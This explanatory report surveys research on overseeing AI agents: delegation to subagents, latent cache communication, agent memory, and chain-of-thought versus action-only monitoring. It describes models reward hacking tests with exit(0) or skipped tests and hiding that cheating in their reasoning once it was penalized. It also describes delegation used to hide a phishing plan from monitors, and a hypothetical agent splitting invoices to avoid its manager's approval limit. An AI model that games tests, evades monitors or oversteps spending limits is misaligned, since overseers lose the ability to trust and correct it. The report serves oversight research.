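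AI-written proofs also repeat arguments that could be proved once as a separate lemma and then cited. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) estimates that AI-written Lean proofs could be shortened this way two to four times as much as those in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Much of the difference comes from automated proof commands, which generate a lot of repetition, but even without them, OpenAI's proofs could be shortened about 1.5 times as much as Mathlib's.

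Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) argues that a proof becomes knowledge only after people have criticized and absorbed it, and calls OpenAI's collection a repository of "dead logical artifacts". *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) argues, more practically, that people who don't understand a subject can't work out which questions they need answered. Similarly, an overseer could have certificates showing that all of an agent's answers are right and still not know what else to ask.

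A proof also doesn't show how it was found. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that only ten of OpenAI's proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. For the rest, readers can't see which approaches the model tried and abandoned. People chose these problems, so we know why the results were sought. But if an agent decided by itself that it needed a theorem as a step towards a larger goal, the proof wouldn't show that goal, and an overseer would have to look for it in the agent's messages, notes and actions.

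## What happens when an agent hands work to other models?

An agent can pass part of a task to another language model much as it runs a program. Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent why the website charges some customers twice.

1. The main model works out in its chain of thought that the fault is probably in the payment code. It writes a request to a second model to read that code and report the likeliest cause.
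2. The second model starts with this request and some general instructions. It reads thirty files, suspects first a slow database and then a rule for resending payments, tests both ideas, and settles on the rule.
3. It sends back a short report, which says that the site resends a payment if the bank takes more than ten seconds to reply.
4. The main model adds the report to its own context and edits the rule.

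As with Claude Code's subagents, the two models' reasoning stays in separate transcripts, and neither model sees the other's. The report leaves out the rejected explanation, the strength of the evidence, and anything else the second model noticed. An overseer with both transcripts can recover these details. The shop's owner may have only the main model's transcript, and then has to trust the report as the main model does.

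*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes handing work to other models as building a stack of texts. Each new subproblem adds a text to the top. The model working on that subproblem reads only that text and passes only its answer to the text below. A reader of the whole stack could therefore know more about the task than any model that worked on it.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a guide for organizations that deploy agents, warns that reviewers may struggle to work out how a decision was made even when every agent keeps a clear log. It recommends recording each handover on a standard form that lists the sender, the receiver, the objective and the delegated task. It also suggests testing how accurately reviewers can reconstruct what happened in finished jobs. The test seems more useful than the form, because a model could fill in the form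 wrongly.

Delegation can also hide the purpose of a request. An agent planning a phishing attack could ask one model for a list of staff with access to a server and another for a polite reminder about passwords. Both requests look like ordinary office work, so a monitor that read only those two models' transcripts would probably find nothing wrong.

### Models called from inside a program

In the shop example, the main model writes its request in words, so it would have to write ten requests to use ten helpers. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) lets a program write the requests instead, so a short loop can send thousands.

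The software stores the user's input as a variable in a Python session. The main model, called the root, receives only the input's length, a short extract and instructions for reaching the rest. It writes code to search the input or cut it into pieces, and the code can send any piece to another model. The replies go into variables too. The root sees only what its code prints, and the software cuts off long printouts. In one run, the root printed the first five lines of a list of 10,731 pairs and then returned the whole list as its answer.

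The scores below are for GPT-5 as the root, with the smaller GPT-5 mini answering the sub-calls.

| Task | Input length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Input in a variable, no sub-calls | Input in a variable, with sub-calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a codebase (CodeQA) | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Research in 1,000 documents (BrowseComp-Plus) | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
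| Comparing how common different kinds of entry are (OOLONG) | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| Listing all matching pairs (OOLONG-Pairs) | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

On the first two tasks, most of the gain came from keeping the input outside the model, whose context holds only 272,000 tokens. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, did slightly better on both when it used GPT-5 and had the input in a file. The sub-calls helped more on the other two tasks, because those require judging the meaning of almost every line, which simple code can't do.

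Further levels of delegation had mixed effects. When sub-calls could make their own sub-calls, to a depth of three, GPT-5's score on the pairs task rose to 76.0. Qwen3-Coder, an open model that made more coding errors, fell from 48 to 32 on OOLONG. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated some of the tests on other models. Without delegation, DeepSeek v3.2 always found a phrase hidden in a long text, but it succeeded only 85% of the time with one level of delegation and 70% with two. On OOLONG, one level raised DeepSeek's score from 0 to 42 and lowered Kimi K2's from 87 to 60.

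Some of the full traces are much easier to follow than others. In one, GPT-5 had to identify a beauty pageant winner from clues about a town festival named after a stew. It searched 1,000 documents for keywords, sent a promising article to a sub-call, got a name back, and made two more calls to check it. The run cost eight cents, and a person could follow the trace in a few minutes.

Qwen3-Coder often made hundreds or thousands of calls for a simple task. In one task, it had to determine whether, among 3,182 questions, those about abstract concepts were more common than those with numerical answers. It made 382 calls in a single step. The code that Zhang and colleagues reproduce from this step covers at most 1,000 of the questions, although the task instructions forbade estimates. This limit is visible in one line of the code but not in the final answer, which was correct.

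In another run, Qwen3-Coder used sub-calls to build a list of matching pairs, stored it in a variable, and had an answer ready to return. It then rebuilt the list several times and wrote out a different, wrong answer without using what it had stored. A log can therefore contain a careful derivation that did not produce the final answer. In this case, an overseer could detect the mismatch by comparing the variable with the answer.

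The method also works on problems that need long reasoning rather than long inputs. On LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made of many linked parts, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% alone, 50.6% as a root with sub-calls, and 65.6% when it also had instructions for splitting up the work. Those instructions told the root to do no mathematics itself, and their template for a sub-call ended with "Return ONLY the final value. No prose, no derivation." The models that answered could still reason before they replied, but this highest-scoring setup deliberately kept that reasoning out of the root's transcript.

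### Do agents need to delegate?

Systems with several agents usually write more text than a single agent, so they may do better just because they reason for longer. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave both the same limit on reasoning tokens. They tested four models with five multi-agent designs on "multi-hop" questions, whose answers depend on several linked facts (for example, where the director of a certain film was born). One design passed the work along a chain of agents, one had two agents debate, and the others split the question into parts, assigned roles, or picked the best of several answers.

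With 1,000 reasoning tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the multi-agent designs between 33.3% and 38.8%. With 10,000, the single agent averaged 42.6% and the multi-agent designs between 38.7% and 42.3%. The single agent did worse than most of the designs only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. Debate had a small lead with the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the harder set of questions. It scored three to five points above the standard single agent at every limit from 500 tokens up, but the differences weren't statistically significant in Tran and Kiela's tests.

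Handovers sometimes lost an answer that an agent had already found. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent got 124 questions right that the chain of agents got wrong. In 23 of them, the right answer appeared in the chain's reasoning but not in its final answer. The single agent also lost answers from its own reasoning, in 9 of the 72 questions that only the chain got right.

Tran and Kiela explain the overall result with a theorem from information theory. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything the single agent can read, and *M* the messages that agents derive from *C*. Then

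*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Anyone who has *C* could produce the same messages and then do whatever the receiver does with them, so the messages can't make a better answer possible.

The theorem is true but is weak evidence about whether delegation is useful in practice, because it leaves out the work needed to get from *C* to *Y*. A chain of thought also derives from the question and adds no information in this sense, yet models need one for long calculations. The theorem also doesn't apply if a helper reads documents that the main agent hasn't, and it assumes that an agent uses its context perfectly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, the chain of agents did better than the single agent, perhaps because it filtered out some of the noise.

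The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. For multi-hop questions that fit in one context, they suggest that models can delegate but don't need to. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, delegation here is a propensity and not a necessity. A developer who wanted to keep sensitive work in one transcript would lose little accuracy by forbidding it, at least on questions of this kind. (The work might take longer, since several agents can run at once and Tran and Kiela limited only tokens.)

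This may not hold for models trained to delegate. Tran and Kiela used models without this training and excluded tasks that require tools. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), an agent trained to delegate solved 88% of the hard tasks, while an agent trained to work alone solved only 48%, even counting every task it solved at least once in 25 attempts. If developers increasingly train models to work in teams, forbidding delegation could reduce performance much more.

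### Sending internal states instead of text

Models are slow to write messages in text, and the text leaves out most of what the sender's network has computed. Several research groups have therefore connected models through their caches, which hold two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token at each layer.

*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min et al., 2025) connects pairs of different models. Both models read the question. A small trained network then takes both caches, converts the sender's into a form that suits the receiver, and adds the result to the receiver's own. A learned switch turns this addition on or off for each layer. The receiver then writes its answer as if it had computed the combined cache itself.

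In one pairing of very small models, a text exchange took 1.6 seconds, including 1.3 seconds for the sender to write an 80-token message. When the sender passed its cache instead, it didn't have to write anything, and the exchange took under half a second. Over four multiple-choice tests, the receiver averaged 37.0% alone, 42.6% with text messages and 48.0% with caches.

Most of that gain seems to come from the connecting network, which Fu and colleagues trained on 500,000 examples, and from the second reading of the question. When they used a copy of the receiver as the sender, which had no extra knowledge to contribute, the average was still 46.4%.

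Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, also removed the written reasoning of all but the last agent. In one version of their LatentMAS system, four copies of the same model work in turn as planner, critic, refiner and solver. The first three reason in hidden vectors, as COCONUT does, for up to 80 steps. Each agent passes its whole cache to the next, and only the solver writes text. LatentMAS requires no additional training.

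The accuracy gain of up to 14.6% reported in the paper's abstract is relative to a single model. Compared with the same agents exchanging text, LatentMAS was about four times as fast, and its average accuracy gain was 2.8% when the agents worked in a chain and 4.6% when specialists reported to a summarizer. On a 2024 mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B agents using text wrote about 38,600 tokens in total and got 53.3% of the problems right. With LatentMAS they wrote about 9,000 tokens and got 56.7% right, which is one more problem out of thirty.

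The log of such a run still contains the solver's written reasoning, but not the planner's plan, the critic's objections or the refiner's changes. If the solver does something harmful, a reader can't tell from the log which agent introduced the idea. The hidden steps also add up across agents, so three agents with 80 steps each could run roughly 240 forward passes between one readable point and the next.

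Zou and colleagues offer a "debug mode" that converts the hidden steps into text. They also found that the vectors occupy much the same region of the model's internal space as the vectors for written words. This suggests that some translation is possible, but an overseer would still need evidence that the translation includes everything that influenced the next agent.

It is unclear how much information passes through these channels. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of such methods, estimates that a token can carry about 15 bits of information and an internal vector about 40,000, but a receiver may use only a tiny part of that capacity. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested this by replacing the sender's message with one it had produced for a different question. In one mathematics test with a small Qwen model, the original messages raised accuracy by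 15 points, and the messages about the wrong question still raised it by 8.3, so only the remaining 6.7 points came from information about the problem. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the agents exchanged much information, and someone reading the log couldn't tell whether they had.

Keeping the caches for later inspection would require a lot of storage. In *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026), the agents exchanged an average of 279 megabytes of cache per task, whereas text would take a few kilobytes. Using caches saved much less time than in the LatentMAS experiments, taking an estimated 2.4 seconds compared with 3.0 for text.

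*SkillMem* (2026) adds an external memory of skills to LatentMAS, and *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) tries to make agents' exchange of internal states more efficient. In both, only the last agent writes text. According to *Beyond tokens*, researchers have settled on using language where people need oversight, such as in final answers, and internal states for messages between agents. But agents do their planning and criticism in those messages, so much of what an overseer would want to read isn't in language.

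These experiments used small open models. Cache-to-Cache needs a trained connector for each pair of models, and LatentMAS needs identical copies of one model, which an AI company running thousands of copies of its own model would already have.

### Specialist models that give no reasons

Some models that agents call write no reasoning. An image classifier might return the word "fracture" and a probability. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, takes an amino acid sequence and returns predicted atom positions, with a confidence score for each part of the protein. Even if the agent's log contains the whole exchange, a reader won't learn from it why the model put an atom where it did.

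In the shop example, the missing reasons were in a second transcript, but a specialist model produces no such transcript, so better logging can't supply one. An overseer can instead compare the model's predictions with laboratory measurements, or alter the input slightly and see how the output changes. These tests show how far to trust the model, but they don't explain any particular answer.

A hidden plan is less of a worry with a specialist model, because a model that only predicts protein shapes has no apparent way to scheme against its users. Any plan would be in the agent's choices about what to ask and how to use the replies. An agent might generate ten thousand variants of a protein, have a specialist model score how strongly each one binds to a target in the body, and keep the best. The log would show the target and the scores, but not why the chosen protein works or whether the agent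 was trying to make a medicine or a poison.

In the main transcript, a number from a protein model looks like a number from a general-purpose model told to return only the final value. The general-purpose model may have reasoned at length before it answered, so an overseer needs to know which model replied and whether anyone kept its transcript.

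## Do files and databases keep an agent's memory readable?

An agent that works on the same job for months produces far more text than its model's context can hold. So it needs external memory, which is information kept outside the context and read back later.

An agent that orders supplies for a bakery might need to remember that a supplier called Harlow delivered flour late twice in March. The table lists six forms this memory could take, roughly from most to least readable.

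| Form | What the system saves | How the agent gets it back | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in text files | "Harlow was late on 3 and 17 March. Use Dunmore for urgent orders." | It opens the file or searches for a word | The whole note |
| Summary that replaces a long conversation | "Prefer Dunmore for urgent orders." | The harness puts it at the start of the new context | The summary, and the conversation if someone kept a copy |
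| Structured database | A row for each delivery, with the supplier, due date and arrival date | It runs a query, such as "all late deliveries since January" | Every row and every query |
| Text with a vector index | The note, plus a list of numbers that represents its meaning | Software compares those numbers with the numbers for the current question | The note, and which notes the software returned |
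| Stored activations | Numbers from inside the network as it read about the deliveries | The harness loads them back into the network | Numbers that mean nothing without a decoding tool |
| Updated weights | Small changes to the model's weights | Nothing needs looking up, because the changes affect every response | The weights before and after, and how the model behaves |

### What each form leaves for a reader

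Unlike a note, which adds to the record, a summary usually replaces part of it. The summary in the table is clear but omits the reason for preferring Dunmore, so a reader who wants that reason needs the original conversation.

A database makes a fact easier to check because each value has a labelled place. *Memory-Orchestrated Semantic System (MOSS)* (Lacasse, Hatier and Baker, 2026) describes a memory built this way. The model decides what to look for, and ordinary database software runs the search in SQL, a standard language for querying tables. MOSS logs every query, so anyone can run it again, and keeps the original conversations and documents in ordinary files. One scholar has used it for about a year, with an index of 110,183 conversation segments and 163,494 documents.

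The logs record the model's queries and the results, but not how the model interpreted those results, so Lacasse and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they say that the logs and queries can always explain why the agent said something. The system also answers most questions from its index, which contains generated summaries and labels for the emotional tone of a conversation. An error in the index could go unnoticed until someone opened the original file.

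Queries are less useful when the agent doesn't know which word or field to look for. Many systems therefore use an embedding model, a network that turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Software converts the agent's question the same way and returns the passages whose lists are closest to it. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists. With only two numbers per list, a question at (3, 4) and a note at (4, 3) have a similarity of 0.96, while a note at (4, −3) scores 0. Real lists often have about a thousand numbers. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

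The vectors in such an index only determine which text the model receives. Goyal and Ray (2026) point out in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* that the model answering the question never sees these vectors. An overseer can read every stored passage and, with a good log, every passage the model was given. The ranking is harder to understand, since a similarity of 0.96 doesn't show which part of the meaning matched. The memory itself is still readable because it is text, but it wouldn't be if the system discarded the passages and fed the vectors straight into the model.

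Stored activations are vectors of that kind, like the caches that agents exchanged in the previous section. Storing them alongside the original text only saves the model from processing that text again. But if the text isn't kept, a person has nothing to read, and hidden computation can build up across sessions without a fixed limit.

An agent that learns by updating its weights has no separate memory to open. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* gives the example of a coding assistant whose weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. After six months, it is no longer the model that its developers evaluated. The developers could compare saved copies of the weights, but a list of billions of small changes wouldn't show that the assistant had, say, learned to stop warning users about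 a certain kind of bug. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues write in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that memory features are already widely used, while changing weights after deployment is still being researched.

### A clear note can be wrong

People can read the first four kinds of memory, but the contents may still be false or incomplete. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) tested whether an agent could recover from an error in its memory.

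The experiment has two sessions. In the first, a model gets a small problem, such as finding the total cost of 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2. The conversation also includes a false statement that the pens come to $27. They cost $18, so the right total is $46, but the model accepts the false figure and arrives at $55. The wrong figure is then reused over several more turns without being checked. Software then compresses the conversation into a memory of limited size. The second session starts with only this memory and a correction such as "the pens subtotal is wrong, recheck that". The model succeeds if it gives exactly the right total.

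Kwon first used handmade memories. When the memory kept the prices and quantities but dropped the wrong total, Llama 3.1 8B recovered the right answer 99% of the time on the arithmetic problems. When it kept the wrong total and dropped the prices, the model never recovered the right answer, and no model could have, because the information needed for the calculation was gone. Adding neutral filler to make the memory longer didn't help.

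Three widely available methods also lost much of this information, each in its own way:

- **Summaries dropped it.** LangChain's running summary tended to keep the conclusion and leave out the list of items. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model that read these memories, recovered 75% of the arithmetic answers.
- **Extracted facts buried it.** Mem0, which uses a language model to pick out facts and store them for later retrieval, kept the prices. But each of its memories contained an average of 38.1 numbers that had never appeared in the first session. Opus recovered only 11% of the answers.
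- **Retrieval missed it.** The correction mentioned a wrong subtotal, so a simple vector search returned the turns that discussed totals. The prices appeared only once, early on, and Opus recovered 7% of the answers. In a smaller test with Llama, a search aimed at the prices did hardly any better.

Some of the extra numbers in mem0's memory were correct calculations from the original figures. Others were invented, including a number of pens that reconciled the real prices with the planted error. A person reading such a memory would understand every line but couldn't tell which numbers came from the conversation.

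The small Llama model had written all of these memories. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the summaries instead and Llama still read them, the recovery rate rose from 38% to 88%. So the summary method seems to work reasonably well with a capable writer. Mem0 didn't improve in the same way, and it produced more fabricated material with the stronger model.

A wrong memory can also be worse than none. On the arithmetic problems, Grok 4.3 always declined to answer when its memory was empty, but gave a wrong total 57% of the time when its memory contained one. The OpenAI and Anthropic models declined in both cases until Kwon required them to enter a number in a form, as many software tools require. Claude Sonnet then repeated the stale total every time, Opus 85% of the time and GPT-5.4 72% of the time. When the memory was empty, none of their forced guesses matched that total.

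The errors in this experiment were planted, and Kwon found a milder effect when the models made their own mistakes. Keeping the source also works only if it fits in the memory, which it often won't for long-running agents. In a test with longer and longer shopping lists, recovery fell from 88% to zero as soon as the list no longer fit.

Agents may also damage good notes by tidying them. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), models kept rewriting their memories as they gained experience on simulated tasks such as shopping online. Each of the seven memory systems tested fell from its peak performance in at least one setting. In another test, four models could inspect, revise and delete their own notes. All four improved at first and then got worse, and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended up performing worse than it did with no memory. Long prompts didn't cause the decline,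 since adding a huge amount of padding changed accuracy by less than four percentage points. An automatic search for better instructions recovered part of the loss, but the instructions it found told the model to distrust its memory.

### What a new model inherits

An agent's notes may outlast the model that wrote them. Goyal and Ray tested what happens when another model takes over. They wrote 48 artificial histories, each with 160 questions about facts, changes, contradictions and links between events. The answers were random codes, so no model could know them from training, and software could grade each answer exactly.

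They stored every history in four formats: the full transcript, a vector index of transcript chunks, notes, and structured facts. Each fact had a subject, a relation and a value, such as "project A, deadline, Friday". Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, wrote the notes and the facts, then answered questions from their own stores and from each other's. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

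| Format | Llama, own store | Llama, Qwen's store | Qwen, own store | Qwen, Llama's store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed structure | 84.6 | 84.5 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| Notes | 37.6 | 47.5 | 47.2 | 33.9 |

(The other two formats don't depend on who does the writing. With the full transcript, Llama scored 71% and Qwen 91%. With the vector index, they scored 53.5% and 56.5%.)

Structured facts passed between the models almost without loss, but notes did not, and the effect of swapping notes depended on which model had written them. Llama did better with Qwen's notes than with its own because Qwen took better notes. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes had kept 85.6% of the evidence needed for the questions, while Llama's had kept only 64.5% despite taking up more space.

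To find out where information went missing, the researchers helped the models in two stages. They first supplied the stored items that contained the answer, which removed the need to search. Then they supplied the original event, which also removed any damage done when the memory was written. If *a* is the normal accuracy, *b* the accuracy with the right stored items and *c* the accuracy with the original event, the shortfall from a perfect score splits into three parts:

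1 − *a* = (*b* − *a*) + (*c* − *b*) + (1 − *c*).

The terms on the right are the losses from retrieval, writing and reading. For notes, writing accounted for 46.7 of the 58.4 percentage points lost (80%). For the vector index, retrieval accounted for 36.4 of the 45 points lost (81%). In both formats, the model lost about eight points by failing to use evidence it had been given.

Rewriting the notes in the new model's style brought no improvement, which suggests that the problem was missing facts, not unfamiliar wording. Missing facts are also hard to restore. Qwen tried to repair Llama's notes in 48 cases. Without the original history, it never regained 90% of the accuracy it reached with fresh notes of its own. With the history, it did so in 34 cases. Llama never succeeded in its repairs, with or without the history, though all its attempts with the history ran out of room before finishing.

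The researchers also upgraded the embedding model behind the vector index. Accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points when they re-embedded every passage with the new version, but by only 5.0 when they re-embedded half. The old and new embeddings weren't properly comparable, but both were lists of 1,024 numbers, so the software ran without an error message. The text of the passages didn't change, so an overseer who had read all of it would have had no reason to suspect that the agent was missing some passages it could otherwise have found.

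These results come from two small models and scripted events. The fixed structure also had an advantage, because Goyal and Ray based it on the same fields they had used to write the histories. A real agent's work would contain many facts with no matching field.

### Does it help that another model can read it?

Llama gained ten points from using notes written by Qwen, a model from a different company, so the notes probably weren't in a code that only Qwen could follow. This is somewhat reassuring for oversight, but it is far from showing that people could follow the notes too. Models learn from much the same text and may pick up the same conventions, including ones that people would miss.

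A memory can also be portable but completely unreadable. Identical copies of a model can exchange caches without any text, as in the LatentMAS experiments, and one copy could use activations that another had stored a month earlier. Readable notes can also transfer poorly between models. Llama's notes worked poorly for Qwen even though they were in ordinary language. A person reading them would have understood them but missed the same facts that Qwen missed.

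A better check would adapt Brown-Cohen and colleagues' test of readability and have people answer the same questions from the notes alone. If people did about as well as the model, they probably got most of what the model got from the notes. If the model did much better, people might not have read all 100 pages carefully, or the model might be using information in the notes that people can't see. Paraphrasing the notes would help distinguish these explanations. Goyal and Ray did not test human readers, and their paraphrasing experiment was about style, so their study doesn't show whether people can get as much from the notes as the model does.

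### Will agents go on storing text?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, treats memory as one of five sources of evidence about what an AI system is doing. Its May 2026 report, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts at AI companies, governments, universities and non-profits. *Loss of Oversight* concludes that current oversight depends on features of AI systems that are likely to erode unless somebody acts to preserve them.

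Readable memory is one of those features. According to Taylor's summary of the report, current systems store their memories and communicate with one another in text. Future systems might store memories as vectors, or keep updating their weights between sessions. Either change would move a system from the upper rows of the table at the start of this section to the bottom two.

The report rates each way that oversight could get worse by likelihood and severity. Likelihood is the chance that a problem reaches the stated severity before AI research and development becomes fully automated, and "likely" means 55–75%. Severity is how much the problem would damage the form of oversight it affects. At the highest level, it would substantially compromise that form of oversight and leave no clear fallback. The summary covers only the highest-rated problems, which include changes to memory and learning.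 The ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers preserve text-based memory where possible and keep logs good enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. Developers can do both now with modest effort, since text is already the normal format. It may be harder to notice if that changes. According to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, developers don't routinely track many of the features that oversight relies on, so some of these features could disappear without anyone realizing. For example, a company that moved its agents' memories into vectors to save time might notice the faster responses but not the loss of readable memory.

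Some memory is already hard for outsiders to inspect. Codex users, for example, can't tell whether the encrypted item in its shortened conversations contains text. The recommendation to preserve text would help them only if someone who could decrypt the item checked it.

### Many clear notes and one unclear decision

Even if every note is accurate and in plain English, it can be hard to work out how a large collection of them led to a decision. Suppose the bakery's agent saves these over six months:

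- *March:* Harlow was late twice. Use Dunmore for urgent orders.
- *May:* Nearly all flour orders are urgent at this time of year.
- *June:* The manager doesn't need to approve orders under £2,000.
- *August:* Dunmore will split a large order into several invoices on request.

In September, the agent buys £9,000 of flour from Dunmore on five invoices of £1,800 each, without the manager's approval. A reviewer who read any one of these notes on the day it was written would have had no reason to object. Together the notes describe a way around the bakery's spending limit, but no single note states it, and the agent may not have planned it. An agent could combine the notes without recognizing that the limit was there for a reason.

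*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes the same weakness in automated safety checks. A harmful course of action can consist of turns that each look harmless, so a check that looks at one turn at a time misses the growing risk. With memory, the risk can grow over many sessions. One bad interaction, such as a supplier's email with hidden instructions for AI agents, can also be stored and affect decisions months later.

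The bakery's case is easy to follow because it has only four notes. Suppose the agent had loaded 30 notes before it placed the order. An overseer could rerun the decision 30 times, removing a different note each time, to see whether the agent still split the invoices. But if two notes both mention the approval limit, removing either one changes nothing, and the overseer could wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Testing every pair takes another 435 runs, and there are more than a billion possible combinations of 30 notes. Most models' outputs also vary from run to run, so each test needs several repeats.

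The notes may have changed too. By September, the agent might have merged the March note into the line "Dunmore is our main flour supplier". The two late deliveries that led to the preference would then be missing, and an overseer would see a settled preference with no apparent origin. Removing a note from the September decision doesn't undo that merging, or the effect the earlier notes had on which orders the agent placed over the summer and so on what it had to write about afterwards.

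Some notes matter because they change the agent's general outlook. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, a 2025 blog post, contrasts a useful belief about which folder reports belong in with the belief that "LLM agents are a type of person". Both could sit in the same file, but the second could affect thousands of decisions without being mentioned in any of them. If many copies of a model share a memory, such a belief could also spread from one copy to the rest. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists this spread among the ways a system's goals might change after release.

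Readable memory should be more useful against long-running deception. According to *Episodic memory in AI agents poses new safety risks*, an agent that deceives people over a long period has to keep track of what it has done and what it has told them. If its memory is in text, an overseer can find those records and compare them with the agent's reports. The agent might disguise the records, but it would then also have to remember how it disguised them.

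Better records would make the bakery's September order easier to explain. The harness could store the date and source of each note, keep old versions when the agent rewrites one, and log which notes the model loaded before each decision. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* also suggests labelling memories by how far the agent should trust them, requiring review before the agent saves some of them, and giving them expiry dates. Deleting the only copy of an expired note could make an investigation harder, so the bakery would need to archive expired notes where the agent can't read them. To rerun the decision, it would also need the version of the model the agent used in September, because a newer version might respond differently to the same notes.

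## How much can an overseer learn from an agent's actions alone?

Most of what an agent passes to programs, files and other models is still text, such as commands, code, messages and notes. If the readable part of its thinking has only moved into this text, an overseer who sees the agent's actions but not its chain of thought should do about as well as one who sees both. OpenAI's researchers have tested this by showing the same work to different monitors, which are language models that read a record of what the agent did and look for something specific, such as cheating. An action-only monitor gets the tool calls, their results and the final answer, but not the reasoning.

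### Two cheats in a training run

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) compared two monitors on a reasoning model that OpenAI was then training. The model had to add features to software so that a set of automatic tests passed. It found two ways to pass the tests without adding the features. One used the command `exit(0)` to quit before all the tests had run, and the other raised an error that made the testing software skip them. Both cheats spread to nearly every training task before the researchers fixed the bugs that allowed them.

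Both monitors were copies of GPT-4o, a weaker model than the agent, and had the same instructions. One received only the agent's actions, and the other also received its reasoning.

| Cheat | Caught from actions | Caught from actions and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting early | 40% | 93% |
| Skipping tests | 80% | 97% |
| Both combined | 60% | 95% |

The second monitor scored higher without raising the alarm indiscriminately. About 77% of its alarms matched one of the two cheats, compared with 81% for the action-only monitor, and some of the remaining alarms were for real cheats of other kinds.

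The action-only monitor had evidence of the cheats in the agent's code. Once people knew about the cheats, a simple text search could find them without any chain of thought, and Baker and colleagues used such a search to establish the true number. But `exit(0)` is an ordinary command with many innocent uses, and a reader can easily miss it in a long record of edits. If the reasoning mentions getting around the tests, the monitor can look for code that does this.

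In a second experiment, with a less advanced model and an easier cheat, a monitor that saw only the reasoning eventually caught nearly every case. Baker and colleagues then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. With enough training, the model still cheated but its reasoning looked harmless, which left its actions as the main evidence.

*CoT Red-Handed* (Arnav, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with models instructed to carry out harmful side tasks. *Unfaithful reasoning can fool chain of thought monitoring*, a forum discussion of an experiment of this kind, reports that monitors caught under 20% of subtle sabotage from actions and about 40% from reasoning. Part of this gap comes from the researchers' definition of a subtle task as one where action-only monitoring caught fewer than half the cases. A monitor that used both actions and reasoning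 caught over 85% of more obvious sabotage, such as tampering with files.

### Thirteen evaluations

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) introduced 13 evaluations that cover a wider range of behavior than cheating on software tests. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a chosen property of an agent's behavior. To measure this, researchers need to know the truth about that property independently of the monitor, and the evaluations establish it in three ways.

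| Type | How researchers know the truth | Tasks with tools | Tasks without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They run a task with and without one change, such as a hint, and compare the agent's behavior | Personal advice when the agent has stored details about the user | Medical diagnosis (two versions), judging who was in the wrong in a personal story, science and mathematics questions with hints, deliberate underperformance |
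| Process | Experts list every known way to solve the problem | None | Mathematics, physics |
| Outcome-property | Software or a judge model checks the result for misbehavior | Two sets of sabotage tasks, tests for scheming, impossible coding tasks, tasks with missing information or broken tools | None |

The score for a monitor is

(share of real cases it flags) × (share of other cases it leaves alone).

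A monitor that flags half the cases at random gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything gets zero. The score also doesn't depend on how often an agent misbehaves, so it can be used to compare models with different rates of misbehavior. Suppose a monitor is right 99% of the time about both good and bad runs, and only 10 of 1,010 runs are bad. It flags about ten bad runs and ten good ones, so half its alarms are false. It would do poorly on measures that count the share of false alarms, but it scores 0.98 here, the same as if half the runs were bad.

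The first factor has to be adjusted for hints, because a single run can't show whether the agent would have picked the hinted answer anyway. In an example from the paper, an agent picks an answer 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time when the hint points to it. The hint must therefore account for at least 60 of every 85 hinted answers, or about 71%. A monitor that flags at least that share of the hinted answers scores 1 on the first factor, and one that flags 50% scores 0.50 divided by 60/85, or about 0.71.

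This is a lenient standard. The agent in the example follows the hint in 80 of the 85 cases and guesses in the other five, so a monitor could miss a quarter of those 80 and still get a full score. For the second factor, Guan and colleagues use the geometric mean of two accuracy figures, one from runs without the hint and one from runs where the agent saw the hint but chose another answer. Otherwise, high accuracy on the easy runs could mask failures on the hard ones. In the process evaluations they set the second factor to 1, since an agent with a wrong answer may have used a valid method and made an arithmetic error.

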